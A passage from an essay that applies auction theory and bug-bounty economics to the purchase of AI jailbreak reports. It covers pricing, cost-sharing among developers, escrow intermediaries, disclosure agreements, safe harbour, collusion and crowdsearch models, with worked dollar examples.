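Matching an attacker's offer also means paying more to people who would never have sold to him. Suppose most finders will accept $5,000, but some have an outside offer of $20,000, and a sale to that buyer would cost the developer $250,000. If 10% of finders have such an offer, a $5,000 bounty costs the developer an average of $29,500 per flaw, including losses from attacks, so paying every finder $20,000 is cheaper. If only 5% do, the average falls to $17,250, and the smaller bounty is cheaper. *Crowdsourcing from Hackers* uses this effect to explain why a company may rationally set a bounty too low to win over every potential attacker. The calculation again includes only the developer's losses, not the public's.

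### When losing bidders care who wins

When a developer bids for a flaw in its own system, the most it should pay depends on who else is bidding. Suppose it would lose $250,000 if a criminal bought the flaw, but only $40,000 if a rival company bought and publicised it. It should be willing to bid up to $250,000 against the criminal but only $40,000 against the rival. In the auctions that Vickrey and Myerson studied, by contrast, a losing bidder gets nothing and doesn't care who won.

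*How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons* (Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti, 1996) analyses sales of this kind. Its main example is Ukraine, which inherited 176 intercontinental missiles from the Soviet Union. The United States and Russia didn't need the missiles but feared another country would get them. Ukraine agreed to give up its nuclear weapons, and received American aid and, reportedly, the cancellation of about $900 million of debt to Russia.

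"How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons" shows that a seller can collect money from people who don't get the object, and sometimes earns the most by selling to nobody. If a criminal would pay $80,000 for a flaw, the developer would win an ordinary ascending auction at about that price. A seller who could credibly threaten to sell to the criminal could demand nearly $250,000 from the developer. Refusing to take part wouldn't protect the developer, because the criminal could still buy the flaw and use it.

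Such a demand may well be extortion. *Crowdsourcing from Hackers* recounts that Uber paid $100,000 to a hacker who extorted it over a flaw, when its highest listed bounty was $10,000. Paying for silence is also risky because a researcher can't prove that she has forgotten a jailbreak, the way a country can show inspectors that it has dismantled its missiles. The developer should instead pay for a report that lets it fix the flaw, because the threat is worthless after that.

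When everyone's gains and losses are known, the best auction for the seller in Jehiel and colleagues' model also maximizes the parties' total benefit. In the example, it would not sell to the criminal, because he gains $80,000 and the developer loses $250,000. This result doesn't always hold when bidders have private information. The total also leaves out losses to customers outside the auction, so the criminal may still win if the developer bears only a small part of the damage.

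### One flaw, several developers

A jailbreak that works on several companies' models creates a similar problem among the defenders. Suppose its finder wants $30,000, and four developers value the report at $27,000, $24,000, $7,800 and $7,800. The report is worth $66,600 to them in total, but none will buy it alone. Each would also prefer that the others pay for it and then share it.

When a vulnerability affects several developers' models, the finder could try to collect a separate bounty from each developer. But if the first developer warns the others, she may lose their payments, so she has a reason to ask it to keep quiet while the other models remain vulnerable. If the developers pool their money, she gets the full price at once and has no reason to object when they share the report.

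*Cost Sharing Security Information with Minimal Release Delay* (Guo, Yang and Babar, 2020) proposes several ways to pool payments without making a profit. The simplest finds the largest group whose members are each willing to pay an equal share. Here all four developers would pay $7,500 and receive the report immediately. But if the two smaller developers each valued it at only $7,000, the larger two would pay $15,000 each, and the smaller two would not receive the report until it was out of date.

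Guo and colleagues protect the others sooner by giving them the report free after a delay. The delay has to be long enough that paying to avoid it is worthwhile. Suppose the report's value falls steadily to zero over 80 days. The developer that values it at $24,000 loses $300 for each day it waits, so it would pay up to $15,000 to avoid a 50-day delay. The smaller developers then get the report on day 50, when it still has some value.

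This version gives developers a reason to lie about what the report is worth to them. If the smaller developers' values are again $7,800, the larger two still pay $15,000 each, because this version minimizes the delay rather than maximizing the size of the group. If the second developer claims a value of only $7,800, a four-way split is the only workable arrangement, and that developer pays $7,500. But if all four claim a value of $7,000, nobody buys the report.

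Guo and colleagues remove the incentive to lie by randomly assigning developers to two groups and using each group's bids to set the other group's delay. This works poorly with four developers, because the sale goes through only if the two larger ones land in the same group, so it fails half the time. The researchers prove that, under certain assumptions, the longest wait is on average at most four times as long as it would be in the previous version with honest bids. That guarantee doesn't help here, because four times 50 days is longer than the report's useful life.

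The simplest version also did better in simulations whenever there were two or more buyers. With ten buyers whose values clustered around half the price, the longest wait averaged 15% of the report's useful life, compared with 54% with random groups. If a few AI developers are buying a report together, they should probably split the price equally.

Even a short delay may be unacceptable if the jailbreak helps people make biological weapons. Developers could instead pay into a shared fund in advance, so that they all receive each report immediately. Guo and colleagues object that fixed subscriptions charge people for flaws that don't affect them, but this matters less if the fund buys only jailbreaks that work on most members' models. The fund should be non-profit. Guo and colleagues cite earlier research showing that a commercial broker can gain by leaking flaws, because attacks on non-subscribers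 make its subscriptions more attractive. A fund that also warned non-members would protect more people, but developers would then have less reason to join, so governments might have to make contributions compulsory.

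## Paying for a secret without leaking it

A shared fund, like any other buyer, has to decide what to pay for a jailbreak. The finder doesn't want to explain it until she is paid, and the buyer doesn't want to pay until it has read the explanation. Arrow's *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) described this as a paradox that affects the sale of any information, because buyers can't know what information is worth until they have it, and by then they have it for free.

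The paradox would disappear if the seller kept legal rights over how others used the information, as a patent holder does, but a researcher has no practical way to enforce such rights over a jailbreak. Arrow suggested that a buyer might instead base the decision on the average value of similar information in the past. Suppose half of all jailbreak reports are worth $4,000 to a developer and half are worth $16,000. If the developer pays the $10,000 average without reading a report first, it overpays for the $4,000 reports, and a researcher with a $16,000 report and an outside offer of $12,000 won't sell to it. If every researcher with a $16,000 report sells elsewhere, the developer pays $10,000 for reports worth $4,000.

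Leppälä (2013) argues in *Arrow's Paradox and Markets for Nonproprietary Information* that a buyer can often tell beforehand whether information would be relevant. The buyer is then unsure whether the seller was able to get it and whether she will disclose it reliably. This fits jailbreaks fairly well. A developer that has chosen ten forbidden questions can work out how much it would value a technique that gets the model to answer all ten, but it doesn't know whether the researcher has one.

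### What each format reveals

With a fixed bounty, the two sides don't have to bargain over a secret. But the researcher still hands over her report before she is paid, and the developer can keep the money by wrongly rejecting it. A developer that wants more reports has a reason to be fair. For example, if it gains $5,000 from each of ten reports a year, losing researchers' trust would cost it $50,000 a year. But it only risks losing that trust if other researchers hear about the unfair rejection, and a non-disclosure agreement may prevent the researcher from showing them what she sent.

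A rising-reward auction has the same problem. Also, when the reward resets, everyone watching learns that somebody has just reported a flaw, which the developer has probably not fixed yet.

If a researcher auctions a flaw to several buyers, she has to describe it to all of them. Suppose each bidder has a 3% chance of leaking the description or working out the flaw from it. With ten bidders, the chance that at least one does so is about 26%. More bidders usually raise the price, but they also increase the risk of disclosure.

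Even a vague description can give a flaw away. In *The Legitimate Vulnerability Market*, Miller (2007) points out that if a seller names the program and says the flaw works before login, a buyer has little code to search. If she says which version introduced the flaw, the buyer can compare that version with the one before. She may reveal all this without attracting competing bidders. According to *Adventures in Disclosure* (Miller, 2008), 97% of WabiSabiLabi's auctions had only one bidder.

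In a procurement auction, a developer that reads every report before choosing the cheapest learns about the flaws the losing bidders found without paying for them. It could instead ask for sealed reports and open only the lowest bidder's. If that report is worthless, the developer pays nothing and opens the next one. This protects the losing bidders but leaves the flaws they found unfixed.

A contest can also collect working attacks from the losers if its rules require everyone to submit what they found. The organiser gets this useful information for free, but the losers still know their attacks and have been paid nothing to keep the attacks secret. A tender largely avoids the valuation problem because the developer pays a firm for a period of work and receives whatever the firm finds. The developer still has to trust the firm with every flaw it discovers.

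### Charlie Miller's two sales

Miller, a security researcher, had worked for the US National Security Agency for five years. In June 2005 he found a flaw in Samba, software that lets Unix computers share files with Windows machines. He spent nearly nine months getting his former employer's permission to release it, then offered it to government agencies in July 2006 through a friend's company, which took a 10% cut.

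One organisation offered $10,000. Miller asked another for $80,000, and it agreed so quickly that he thought he had asked for too little. The price depended on whether his attack would work on a particular version of Linux, and it didn't yet. He handed over the attack the next day, without payment or a signed contract, so that the buyer could try to adapt it.

Two weeks later the buyer was still testing. Miller couldn't stop it from taking the attack without paying, so he published a coded proof that he had known about the flaw. He then agreed to a price of $50,000, whether or not the attack worked on the buyer's version, and received a cheque in September. He said personal contacts made the sale possible by leading him to the buyer and giving it some confidence that he wouldn't sell the flaw again.

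An acquaintance of Miller's found the second flaw, in Microsoft PowerPoint, on 20 January 2007. Miller offered it to the government five days later and to security companies on 10 February. He guessed that a company might pay $20,000, received offers as low as $5,000, and negotiated one buyer up from $8,000 to $12,000. Then he learned that Microsoft had patched the flaw on 13 February. He had been ready to send the attack to this buyer, a foreign company, before receiving any money.

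Miller had trouble pricing his flaws mainly because he had almost nothing to compare them with. The prices he could find ranged from Mozilla's $500 bounty to the $250,000 that a government official said some people paid. Schneier writes in *The Vulnerabilities Market and the Future of Security* that the market matured substantially in the years after Miller's account, so pricing may have become easier. But even with more buyers and better price information, one side still has to trust the other first.

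The Samba flaw remained unpatched for eight months after Miller sold it to a buyer that kept it secret. Someone else eventually found it and, by Miller's estimate, received about $5,000 from a buyer that passed flaws on for repair. That was about a tenth of what Miller's buyer had paid.

### Proving that a jailbreak works

Miller's coded proof was a hash, a short string calculated from a longer text. Nobody can feasibly work backwards from a good hash to a long, unpredictable text, but anyone who receives the text can repeat the calculation and check that it matches. If a researcher publishes the hash of her report on 1 May, she can later prove that the report existed by that date, which helps if the developer claims to have found the flaw in June. The hash doesn't prove that the jailbreak works or stop a buyer from using a report it hasn't paid for.

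Miller suggested that a seller could show that an attack works without revealing it by meeting the buyer in person. The buyer brings a copy of the software and installs it on the seller's computer. The seller runs the attack and then takes the computer home. This is slow and expensive, and a very skilled seller could tamper with the computer.

It also doesn't suit most AI models, which run on the developer's servers. A researcher has to send her jailbreak attempts to the developer to test them, so the developer may be able to read a successful one before she reports it. Anthropic says its bounty is partly meant to test whether its monitoring can detect vulnerabilities. Participants also agree that Anthropic may use, store, share or publish what they submit to its products in connection with the programme, indefinitely and "without further obligation". A developer with terms like these should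 promise that a jailbreak its monitors notice during a participant's testing still counts as hers if she reports it within a few days.

A trusted intermediary could give both sides more protection. The developer would put $20,000 in escrow with the intermediary and supply a copy of the model and filter in a controlled test environment. The researcher would run her jailbreak there on the secret questions, and the intermediary would tell the developer only the score. If the score passed, the intermediary would send the report to the developer and the money to the researcher.

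In Ozment's scheme the intermediary also hides testers' identities, which protects them from retaliation by the developer or by criminals. He acknowledges that the intermediary will find reports harder to check because it will know less about the product than the developer does. An automatic test makes checking easier. But the jailbreak or the model could also leak from the intermediary. Escrow secures the payment, but if the sale falls through, the intermediary's staff will still know what they saw.

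The developer should also fix its severity rules before the test, so that it can't lower a report's grade after reading it. Publishing the full rules would reveal the forbidden questions, so the developer could instead publish a hash of the rules and give the full text to the intermediary, which would later confirm that nobody had changed it. Someone could still exploit the wording of fixed rules.

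### When the intermediary gains from a leak

An intermediary that pays people who find flaws, then sells warnings so that subscribers can protect themselves, may profit when other people are attacked. *Market for Software Vulnerabilities? Think Again* (Kannan and Telang, 2005) compares such a business with a body like CERT, a computer emergency response team that receives reports from volunteers and warns the public.

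Suppose a company has a 2% chance of losing $100,000 through a certain flaw. It would pay an intermediary up to $2,000 for a warning that let it avoid the loss. If the intermediary leaks the flaw and the chance of loss without a warning rises to 10%, the warning is worth $10,000. With 50 such clients, the intermediary could charge a total of $500,000 instead of $100,000, while companies that don't subscribe would face the higher risk.

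In the model, an unregulated business of this kind almost always leaves society worse off than the unpaid public system, even though its payments encourage people to look for flaws. The result depends on assuming that the business maximises profit and can leak information when leaking is profitable. If it can't or doesn't leak, social welfare improves, and a regulated business can do better than the unpaid system under some conditions.

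Kannan and Telang also consider a publicly funded buyer that aims to maximise social welfare, and find that it always does better than the market. Such a buyer can reward finders without having to make its warnings more valuable to subscribers, so it has no reason to expose non-subscribers.

Real intermediaries have reputations to protect, which may stop them from leaking. Miller reports that Microsoft patched at least 17 flaws in 2006 that had come from two companies with buying programmes. Public funding alone doesn't ensure that flaws get repaired. Miller offered the Samba flaw to government agencies, and he says that the buyers who pay the most don't tell the software's maker. A public institute that buys jailbreaks should therefore be required to report them to every affected developer and barred from keeping them for its own use.

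### What participants may say

Anthropic and OpenAI both make participants in their private jailbreak programmes sign non-disclosure agreements. In April 2026 OpenAI said that its agreement covered all prompts, completions, findings and communications. It still required an agreement in July, when it made the programme permanent.

Anthropic's more detailed terms let participants say that the programme exists and that they belong to it. They need permission to reveal the test questions, how the safeguards work, which models they tested or who else took part. They also need permission to publish a jailbreak, even after the flaw is fixed. Anthropic may publish the data, so participants are bound to much stricter secrecy than the company is.

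OpenAI's policy for software vulnerabilities is more balanced. OpenAI asks people not to publicise the details while it works on a fix, and in return it promises to share their reports only with relevant partners.

Stricter secrecy makes sense for biological jailbreaks. The private programmes pay for jailbreaks that could help someone make a weapon, and these may keep working on other companies' models after one developer has fixed its own. Publishing a jailbreak that only produces rude language or easily searchable information would do little harm, and ITPro reports that OpenAI's public safety bounty excludes such jailbreaks.

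But an agreement that never expires prevents researchers from learning from old findings, and it can hide a slow repair or an unfair rejection. It also can't stop someone willing to break it, especially if she sells the jailbreak anonymously or lives where the developer can't easily sue. Miller likewise noted that buyers who pay for exclusive rights will struggle to prove that the seller sold the flaw again under another name.

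A publication deadline, such as 90 days, gives the developer a reason to hurry, because the researcher may publish once it passes whether or not the developer has repaired the flaw. Miller complained in 2008 that Oracle had taken more than two years to produce a patch. He also suggested that a seller could threaten to publish a flaw if a buyer took it without paying, since publication would make the flaw worthless to both of them.

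Publishing a software flaw at least lets customers switch off the faulty program. Customers can do much less about a biological jailbreak, and publishing it would give it to attackers. Under a better rule for these jailbreaks, the researcher could take an unrepaired jailbreak to a public institute after 90 days. Once the affected developers had repaired it, she could publish a general account without the working text. The deadline would achieve little unless the institute had the power to make developers act.

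### Researchers' objections and safe harbour

Longpre and colleagues surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found that nine allowed public disclosure but only three allowed anonymity. The nine included OpenAI's and Anthropic's channels on bounty platforms, although the companies' private jailbreak programmes have much tighter disclosure rules. Researchers told the team that the rules on anonymity and disclosure were unclear. The team also notes that many people post jailbreaks on social media, sometimes irresponsibly, and attributes this partly to the difficulty of finding the right place to report them.

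Researchers also worry about legal trouble. Kesan and Hayes, in *Bugs in the Market*, criticise governments for letting software companies sue people who plan to demonstrate serious flaws at conferences. Miller listed freedom from lawsuits as one advantage of selling a flaw quietly instead of reporting it to the software's maker. A developer that threatens researchers with legal action may therefore drive them towards other buyers.

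A safe harbour is a promise not to sue or ban someone who follows stated rules when testing a system. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) argued for one in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. They said that companies' terms of service made some researchers afraid of losing their accounts or facing legal action for good-faith work. They considered the companies' own access programmes a poor substitute because these admitted too narrow a range of people and weren't independent.

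Legal risk also raises the bounty a developer has to offer. A researcher with a $10,000 entry cost and a one-in-five chance of being paid needs a $50,000 bounty to break even. A 1% chance of a $100,000 legal bill raises her average cost to $11,000 and the bounty she needs to $55,000. A credible safe harbour would save the developer the extra $5,000.

In 2024 OpenAI promised safe harbour under its security bounty to researchers who followed its policy when studying model behaviour, although it normally paid nothing for those reports. Such a promise doesn't bind prosecutors or other companies, and the developer that made it usually decides whether a researcher followed the rules. A criminal could also claim to be a researcher, but the developer can reduce that risk by requiring people to stop once they have demonstrated the flaw, report it promptly and delete any dangerous answers. The developer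 can offer safe harbour without letting anyone publish a working jailbreak.

### Holding back part of the reward

A finder who has collected her bounty can still sell the flaw to an attacker before the developer repairs it. Even if she tells the buyer that the developer knows about the flaw, he will pay whatever a short-lived flaw is worth to him. Ozment proposed reducing the reward by some fraction if attackers use the flaw before the repair is ready.

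Suppose the developer offers $20,000 and holds back 30%, or $6,000, until then. If the developer always detects misuse, a finder who cares only about money won't resell the flaw for less than $6,000. If the developer detects misuse half the time, she loses $3,000 on average by reselling, so the holdback deters only sales for less than $3,000.

The speed of the repair therefore matters as much as the amount held back. If an attacker can earn $500 a day from the flaw, it is worth at most $3,000 to him when the repair takes six days and $15,000 when it takes 30. To deter a $15,000 sale with a 50% chance of detection, the developer would have to hold back $30,000, which is more than the whole reward. Ozment also warns that the developer must always pay something, so that people keep reporting flaws that criminals already have. Someone who bought this flaw on the black market for $10,000 could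 still make $4,000 by reporting it.

The penalty can also fall on an innocent finder, because an attacker may discover the same flaw without her help. If attackers have a 0.2% chance of finding and using it each day, and the developer always notices, she loses about $350 on average if the repair takes 30 days and about $990 if it takes 90. She has no control over how long the repair takes, and the developer saves $6,000 if an attack happens before it is finished. The developer should at least agree to pay the remainder after 30 days unless the flaw has been misused by then, and to let an intermediary decide whether the evidence points to the finder.

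A quick repair may not be enough when a jailbreak works on several companies' models. Once the first developer has repaired its filter and paid the last $6,000, the finder can sell the jailbreak for use against the other companies without losing any of her payment. The developer could hold the $6,000 until those companies have made their repairs too, but an honest finder would then have to wait for companies that have no obligation to her.

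## When few researchers are qualified

A vulnerability is easier to keep secret when only a few researchers can find it. But those researchers can also charge more for their work, and they may all know each other.

### How the price depends on the number of bidders

Suppose a developer wants one testing job done, and the bidders' costs are again spread evenly from $0 to $10,000. With *n* bidders, the developer pays an average of $20,000/(*n* + 1) in either auction, which is the average second-lowest cost.

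| Bidders | Average price | Average profit per bidder, counting losers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $6,667 | $1,667 |
| 3 | $5,000 | $833 |
| 4 | $4,000 | $500 |
| 9 | $2,000 | $111 |

A third bidder saves the developer $1,667, but a tenth would save only about $180.

The developer should count only researchers who can do the job for less than it is worth. If the job is worth $10,000 and five of the seven researchers on its list would need more than that, the developer might expect to pay $2,500 but end up paying $6,667.

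The spread of costs matters as much as the number of bidders. If two bidders' costs both fall between $4,000 and $5,000, the average price is $4,667, so the winner makes little profit even with only one competitor.

### What one more bidder is worth

*Auctions Versus Negotiations* (Bulow and Klemperer, 1996) argues that a seller with no negotiating skill but one extra bidder does better than a skilled negotiator without that bidder. The argument also works for buyers. Suppose a job is worth $10,000 to the developer, and each expert's minimum fee is independently equally likely to be any amount from $0 to $10,000. If only one expert is available, the developer's best take-it-or-leave-it offer is $5,000. The expert accepts half the time, so the developer gains $2,500 on average. With a second expert and a plain auction, the average gain rises to $3,333.

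In the proof, each purchase adds an amount to the developer's average gain, here $10,000 minus twice the expert's cost. For an expert chosen at random, this amount averages zero. A developer negotiating with one expert gets that expert's amount or zero, whichever is larger, because it can refuse to buy. A developer that auctions the job between two experts gets the larger of their two amounts. The second expert's amount also averages zero but is sometimes well above it, so adding a second expert is worth more than being able to refuse.

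A second expert helps even more when the developer badly needs the work. If the job is worth $20,000, the developer can't risk a refusal, so its best offer to a single expert is $10,000. Adding a second expert saves the developer $3,333.

The result requires the extra bidder to be as promising as the others. In this example, she is worth adding only if there is at least a 75% chance that she can do the job for $10,000 or less. Otherwise the developer would do better to make the first expert a firm offer.

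An expert may offer a discount if the developer agrees not to approach anyone else. Bulow and Klemperer advise sellers to refuse such deals. Their example is the film company Paramount, which agreed in 1993 to sell itself to Viacom on terms that discouraged a rival bidder, QVC. Paramount's board argued that these terms had secured a better price, but the Delaware courts sided with QVC.

### When bidding is expensive

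The 1996 paper doesn't analyse how the selling method affects the number of bidders. That omission matters for AI testing because a firm may have to study the system before it can quote a price.

Suppose preparing a bid costs $600, and a firm learns what the work would cost it only by preparing one. If firms decide in turn and can see how many have already entered, the third enters because it expects to make $833 before subtracting the $600, but a fourth would expect only $500 and stays out. The developer gets three bids even if it invites more firms.

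The developer could pay firms to bid. Paying $100 to each of four firms would be just enough to persuade the fourth to enter, and the average price would fall from $5,000 to $4,000. After paying the $400 in subsidies, the developer would save $600. Attracting a fifth firm would cost more than it saved.

Inviting more firms can even leave the developer worse off. *Entry and Competition Effects in First-Price Auctions* (Li and Zheng, 2009) studies highway mowing contracts in Texas and shows that a buyer's expected cost can rise with the number of potential bidders. The same can happen here if firms must decide simultaneously whether to enter, without knowing who else will bid. With four firms invited, each enters about 91% of the time, and the developer gains about $5,620 on average. With ten, each enters about 38% of the time, and the average gain falls to about $5,340. The chance of getting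 at most one bid rises from 0.2% to 6%.

The developer could instead approach firms one at a time and stop when it gets a good quote. Bulow and Klemperer (2009), in *Why Do Sellers (Usually) Prefer Auctions?*, find that this wastes less effort than an auction but usually leaves the organiser worse off, because the first bidder can make an offer just good enough to keep others away.

In the example, if there is a long queue of firms, any firm with a cost below $6,000 can quote $6,000. The next firm doesn't know whether the first one's cost is $500 or $5,900. It would make an average of $600 by competing, which only covers the cost of its bid, so it stays out. The developer pays $6,000, compared with $5,000 in the auction. The winner's cost and everyone's bidding expenses together average $4,000, compared with $4,300 in the auction. The firms keep that $300 saving and receive another $1,000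 from the developer.

Experienced traders seem to know this. In a poll that Bulow and Klemperer cite, about 80% of private equity firms preferred auctions when selling, and about 90% preferred to avoid them when buying.

A developer that approaches firms one at a time can strengthen its bargaining position by offering to pay a second firm's bidding costs if the first firm's quote is too high. The first firm may lower its quote in response to the threat alone.

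The comparison assumes that firms know nothing about their own costs until they pay to enter. Roberts and Sweeting (2013) let firms have some idea of their costs beforehand, so the stronger ones are more likely to enter. This better describes jailbreak specialists, who usually know whether they are good at jailbreaking.

### Collusion

Two bidders who would have competed the price down to $6,667 can instead agree that only the cheaper one will bid. She can then ask for the full $10,000, and they can split the extra $3,333, which is about $1,667 each. Nine bidders could gain $8,000 from the same agreement, but that is only $889 each, and any of them could break it by secretly bidding $9,900.

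A price ceiling limits how much the developer loses when bidders collude. Without one, collusion between two bidders eliminates the developer's $3,333 gain. With a $5,000 ceiling, the developer gains $4,167 on average if they compete and $3,750 if they collude. The ceiling therefore matters more in a small market, provided that bidders believe the developer will stick to it.

Testers can also collude in a rising-reward auction by agreeing not to report anything until the reward reaches a certain level. Ozment recommends keeping the number of testers secret, so that a group can't be sure it includes everyone. If testers also use pseudonyms, the group can't easily identify and punish a member who reports early. When there are few testers, Ozment would instead publish an approximate number to attract more.

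He suggests that the intermediary count testers without requiring registration, by charging lower reporting fees to those who registered at least three months earlier. He also warns against giving testers an official discussion group. Anthropic's ban on naming other participants without permission may therefore make collusion harder, whatever its original purpose.

Keeping the number of bidders secret can also lower the price in a sealed first-price auction. If two bidders believe there are four, they add smaller margins, and the developer pays $5,000 on average instead of $6,667. But the developer shouldn't lie about the number, since people in a small field will probably find out.

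An employee can also collude with an outsider. Ozment describes an engineer who plants a subtle flaw for a friend to report, then shares the reward. He suggests contractual penalties and sting operations, in which security staff pose as testers and try to tempt engineers. He doubts that a company can remove the risk completely.

### Bargaining with a single expert

Sometimes only one researcher can do the job. Suppose her work is worth $80,000 to the developer and costs her $30,000. Any price in between leaves both better off, and if they divide the $50,000 gain equally, the developer pays $55,000.

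Now suppose a less skilled firm would charge $40,000 for work worth $50,000. The developer could gain $10,000 by hiring that firm, so only the other $40,000 of the gain depends on a deal with the expert. If they split that equally, the developer pays her $50,000, which is $5,000 less than it would pay without the alternative. A developer should therefore get a quote from its second choice before negotiating with the expert.

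A retainer pays an expert to be available for a set amount of work. It can be better than repeated bidding when the system takes a long time to learn. If learning a filter takes 40 hours at $100 an hour, giving three evaluations to the same person saves $8,000 compared with hiring three different people. With a retainer, fewer people also learn about the flaws, and somebody is available when a release date changes.

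But once the expert has learned the filter, replacing her would cost $4,000 in learning time, so she can raise her price by nearly that much. The developer can prevent this by inviting bids for a year's work at a fixed hourly rate before anyone has learned the filter. The contract should also guarantee her a minimum number of hours, or she may learn the system and then get no work.

A retainer also gives researchers a stronger incentive to please the developer, because a year's income depends on renewal. This matters less if the developer only wants to find and fix flaws.

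### How much the best researchers find

A retainer makes sense if a few experts can find most of the flaws. The evidence from software is mixed. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* examines 35 bounty programmes on HackerOne, with data up to February 2016. Within a programme, the share of researchers who had found more than a given number of bugs fell by about two-thirds each time that number doubled. Most researchers therefore found very few bugs and a small group found many, but no single researcher could find most of the bugs in a programme.

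Researchers also ran out of ideas. A researcher's chance of finding another bug in the same programme fell quickly with each one she found, and her rewards didn't rise fast enough to compensate. The study recommends recruiting newcomers instead of trying harder to keep successful researchers. It criticises Uber's plan to use its bounty to select a group of experts to hire, partly because people who don't expect a job may lose interest.

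Programmes with twice as many researchers found about 2.1 times as many bugs. Programmes with more bugs to find probably attract more researchers, so this doesn't prove that the extra researchers account for the whole difference.

Bounties also compete for the same researchers. Each new programme launched in a month was associated with about one fewer report to each existing programme. After a launch, the rate of discovery usually fell, and by the tenth week it was about 40% of its first-week level. A developer can therefore lose testers even if its own bounty stays the same.

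The top ten people in the 2025 agent challenge won 31% of the prize money. Prize money is an imperfect measure of skill, though, because it also depends on the scoring rules and how much time people had.

A developer may not already know the best people. After Google raised its rewards, a small group of newcomers was unusually productive. An invitation-only programme like GitHub's higher tier needs a way for such people to get in. A developer could keep one expert on retainer for a year to use what she has learned, and still invite a few new people to each campaign.

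### How many people will search for a prize

The number of people a developer invites can differ greatly from the number who search. *Crowdsearch* (Gersbach, Mamageishvili and Pitsuwan, 2023) models each person's decision whether to search. Each person knows her own cost of searching but not anyone else's. If she searches, she has a fixed chance of finding the flaw. The developer gives one prize to a randomly chosen finder.

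Everyone with a cost below some threshold searches, and everyone else stays out. A person exactly at the threshold expects to win just enough to cover her cost. If *n* people are invited, the threshold *x* satisfies

*x* = *V*[1 − (1 − *qF*(*x*))ⁿ] / [*nF*(*x*)],

where *V* is the prize, *q* is a searcher's chance of success and *F*(*x*) is the share of people with costs of at most *x*. The expression in the first square brackets is the chance that somebody finds the flaw, and *nF*(*x*) is the average number of searchers.

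Suppose the filter has a flaw, the prize is $50,000, each searcher has a 20% chance of success, and costs are spread evenly from $4,000 to $20,000.

| People invited | Highest cost at which someone searches | Average number of searchers | Chance that someone finds the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $8,860 | 1.5 | 27% |
| 20 | $7,070 | 3.8 | 54% |
| No limit | $4,000 | 11.2 | 89% |

If all five invited researchers searched, the chance of someone finding the flaw would be 67%, and if twenty were invited and all searched, it would be nearly 99%. Most don't search because they might find nothing, or find the flaw and lose the prize to someone else.

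Even an unlimited number of searchers doesn't guarantee success, because each search costs at least $4,000 and their combined expected winnings can't exceed $50,000. On average, the prize pays for about 11 searches. That leaves about an 11% chance that nobody succeeds and the developer keeps the money. The chance of success would approach 100% only if some people were willing to search for almost no pay, perhaps because they enjoy it.

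A higher prize supports more searches. If finding the flaw is worth $250,000 to the developer, the best prize in the model is about $54,900 when the number of researchers is unlimited, which gives a 92% chance of success. But if there is only a 50% chance that the flaw exists, the prize has to be twice as large to attract the same number of researchers.

Inviting more people can also lower the chance of success. In one of the paper's examples, converted to dollars, the prize is $10,000, anyone who searches will find the flaw, and most people's search costs are close to $10,000. With two people invited, each searches about 17% of the time, and the chance that at least one finds the flaw is 31.1%. With four, each expects more competition and searches only about 8% of the time, so the chance falls to 29.2%.

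This loss is small, and it occurs only if the flaw is fairly easy to find. Gersbach and colleagues prove that if each searcher's chance of success is low enough, inviting more people always helps. Universal jailbreaks of a strong filter probably meet that condition. A developer has better reasons, such as the risk of a leak, to limit invitations to a programme that looks for them.

### One prize or several

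A single prize gives the developer the best chance of finding the flaw. If the developer moves part of the money to a second prize, it pays that part only when two people succeed, so a researcher deciding whether to search is less likely to receive it.

The developer may still gain from a second prize if its first was too large. Suppose two people have search costs between $0 and $10,000, anyone who searches will find the flaw, and finding it is worth $20,000 to the developer. With one $10,000 prize, the chance of success is 89%, and the developer gains about $8,890 on average after paying the prize. Splitting the money into prizes of $7,500 and $2,500 lowers the chance of success to 84%, but it also lowers the average payout from about $8,890 to $7,200, so the developer's average gain rises to $9,600.

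A single prize of about $8,570 would produce the same gain. A developer that can choose the total should therefore offer one prize of the right size. The model leaves out other reasons to offer several prizes, such as testers' dislike of risk and the value of different findings.

### Adding a paid expert to the crowd

A developer can also pay an expert to search alongside the crowd. In the $50,000 example with five invited researchers, suppose the developer adds an expert who always searches, has a 20% chance of success and can also win the prize. The chance that someone finds the flaw rises from 27% to 39%. It would rise to 42% if the five researchers searched as often as before, but some of them stay out because of the extra competition.

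Adding a weak expert can reduce the overall chance of success. In the example where most costs are close to $10,000, that chance falls from 31.1% to 29.2% when an expert with an 11% chance of success joins the two invited researchers.

The developer can avoid this by promising outsiders the full prize even if the expert has already found the same flaw, although it will sometimes pay for a duplicate. It can also have the expert search first, and open the bounty once it has repaired the flaws she finds. But that takes longer, and the remaining flaws may be harder to find.

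### Planting a flaw to encourage searching

Researchers may stay away because they doubt there is anything to find. Gersbach, Pitsuwan and Blieske (2024), in *Artificial Bugs for Crowdsearch*, suggest that the developer plant a flaw and offer a reward for finding it too.

In the paper's main example, again converted to dollars, a developer with a $5,000 prize budget invites two people whose search costs are spread evenly from $0 to $10,000. There is a 50% chance that a real flaw exists. If it exists, each person who searches has a 50% chance of finding it, and finding it would be worth $20,000 to the developer. If the developer offers the whole $5,000 for the real flaw, people search only if their costs are below about $1,210. A real flaw then has about a 12% chance of being found, and the developer gains $880 on average.

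Now suppose the developer offers about $3,400 for the real flaw and $1,600 for a planted one that every searcher will find. People with costs up to about $2,220 will search. The chance of finding the real flaw rises to 21%, and the developer's average gain rises to $1,110.

The planted flaw helps because the developer can't promise more than $5,000, and a reward is a much stronger incentive when the flaw certainly exists than when it may not. If the developer could offer about $9,400 or more for the real flaw, it wouldn't need to plant one. One planted flaw is enough, because the flaw that is easiest to find attracts the most searching per dollar.

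In the model, anyone who starts completes a full search. In practice, a researcher might find the easy flaw, collect $1,600 and stop. The developer can reduce this problem by planting a flaw that people are likely to find only after doing much of the work needed to find a real one.

The organization also has to prove that the flaw was planted. Otherwise, it could falsely call a real flaw artificial and pay the smaller reward. It can publish a hash of the planted flaw's description before the search and reveal the description afterwards. A notary could do the same job. Gersbach and colleagues also discuss zero-knowledge proofs, which could show at the start that a flaw exists without revealing where it is, but these are still difficult to produce for practical software.

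The developer can also use planted flaws to decide which reports to read first, since people who found the planted flaw have shown that they really searched. It can also estimate the number of serious searchers. If each has a 50% chance of finding the planted flaw and 12 people report it, there were probably about 24. A developer should plant jailbreaks only in a test copy, because attackers could find one planted in the live product.

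### Whether AI tools make the pool larger

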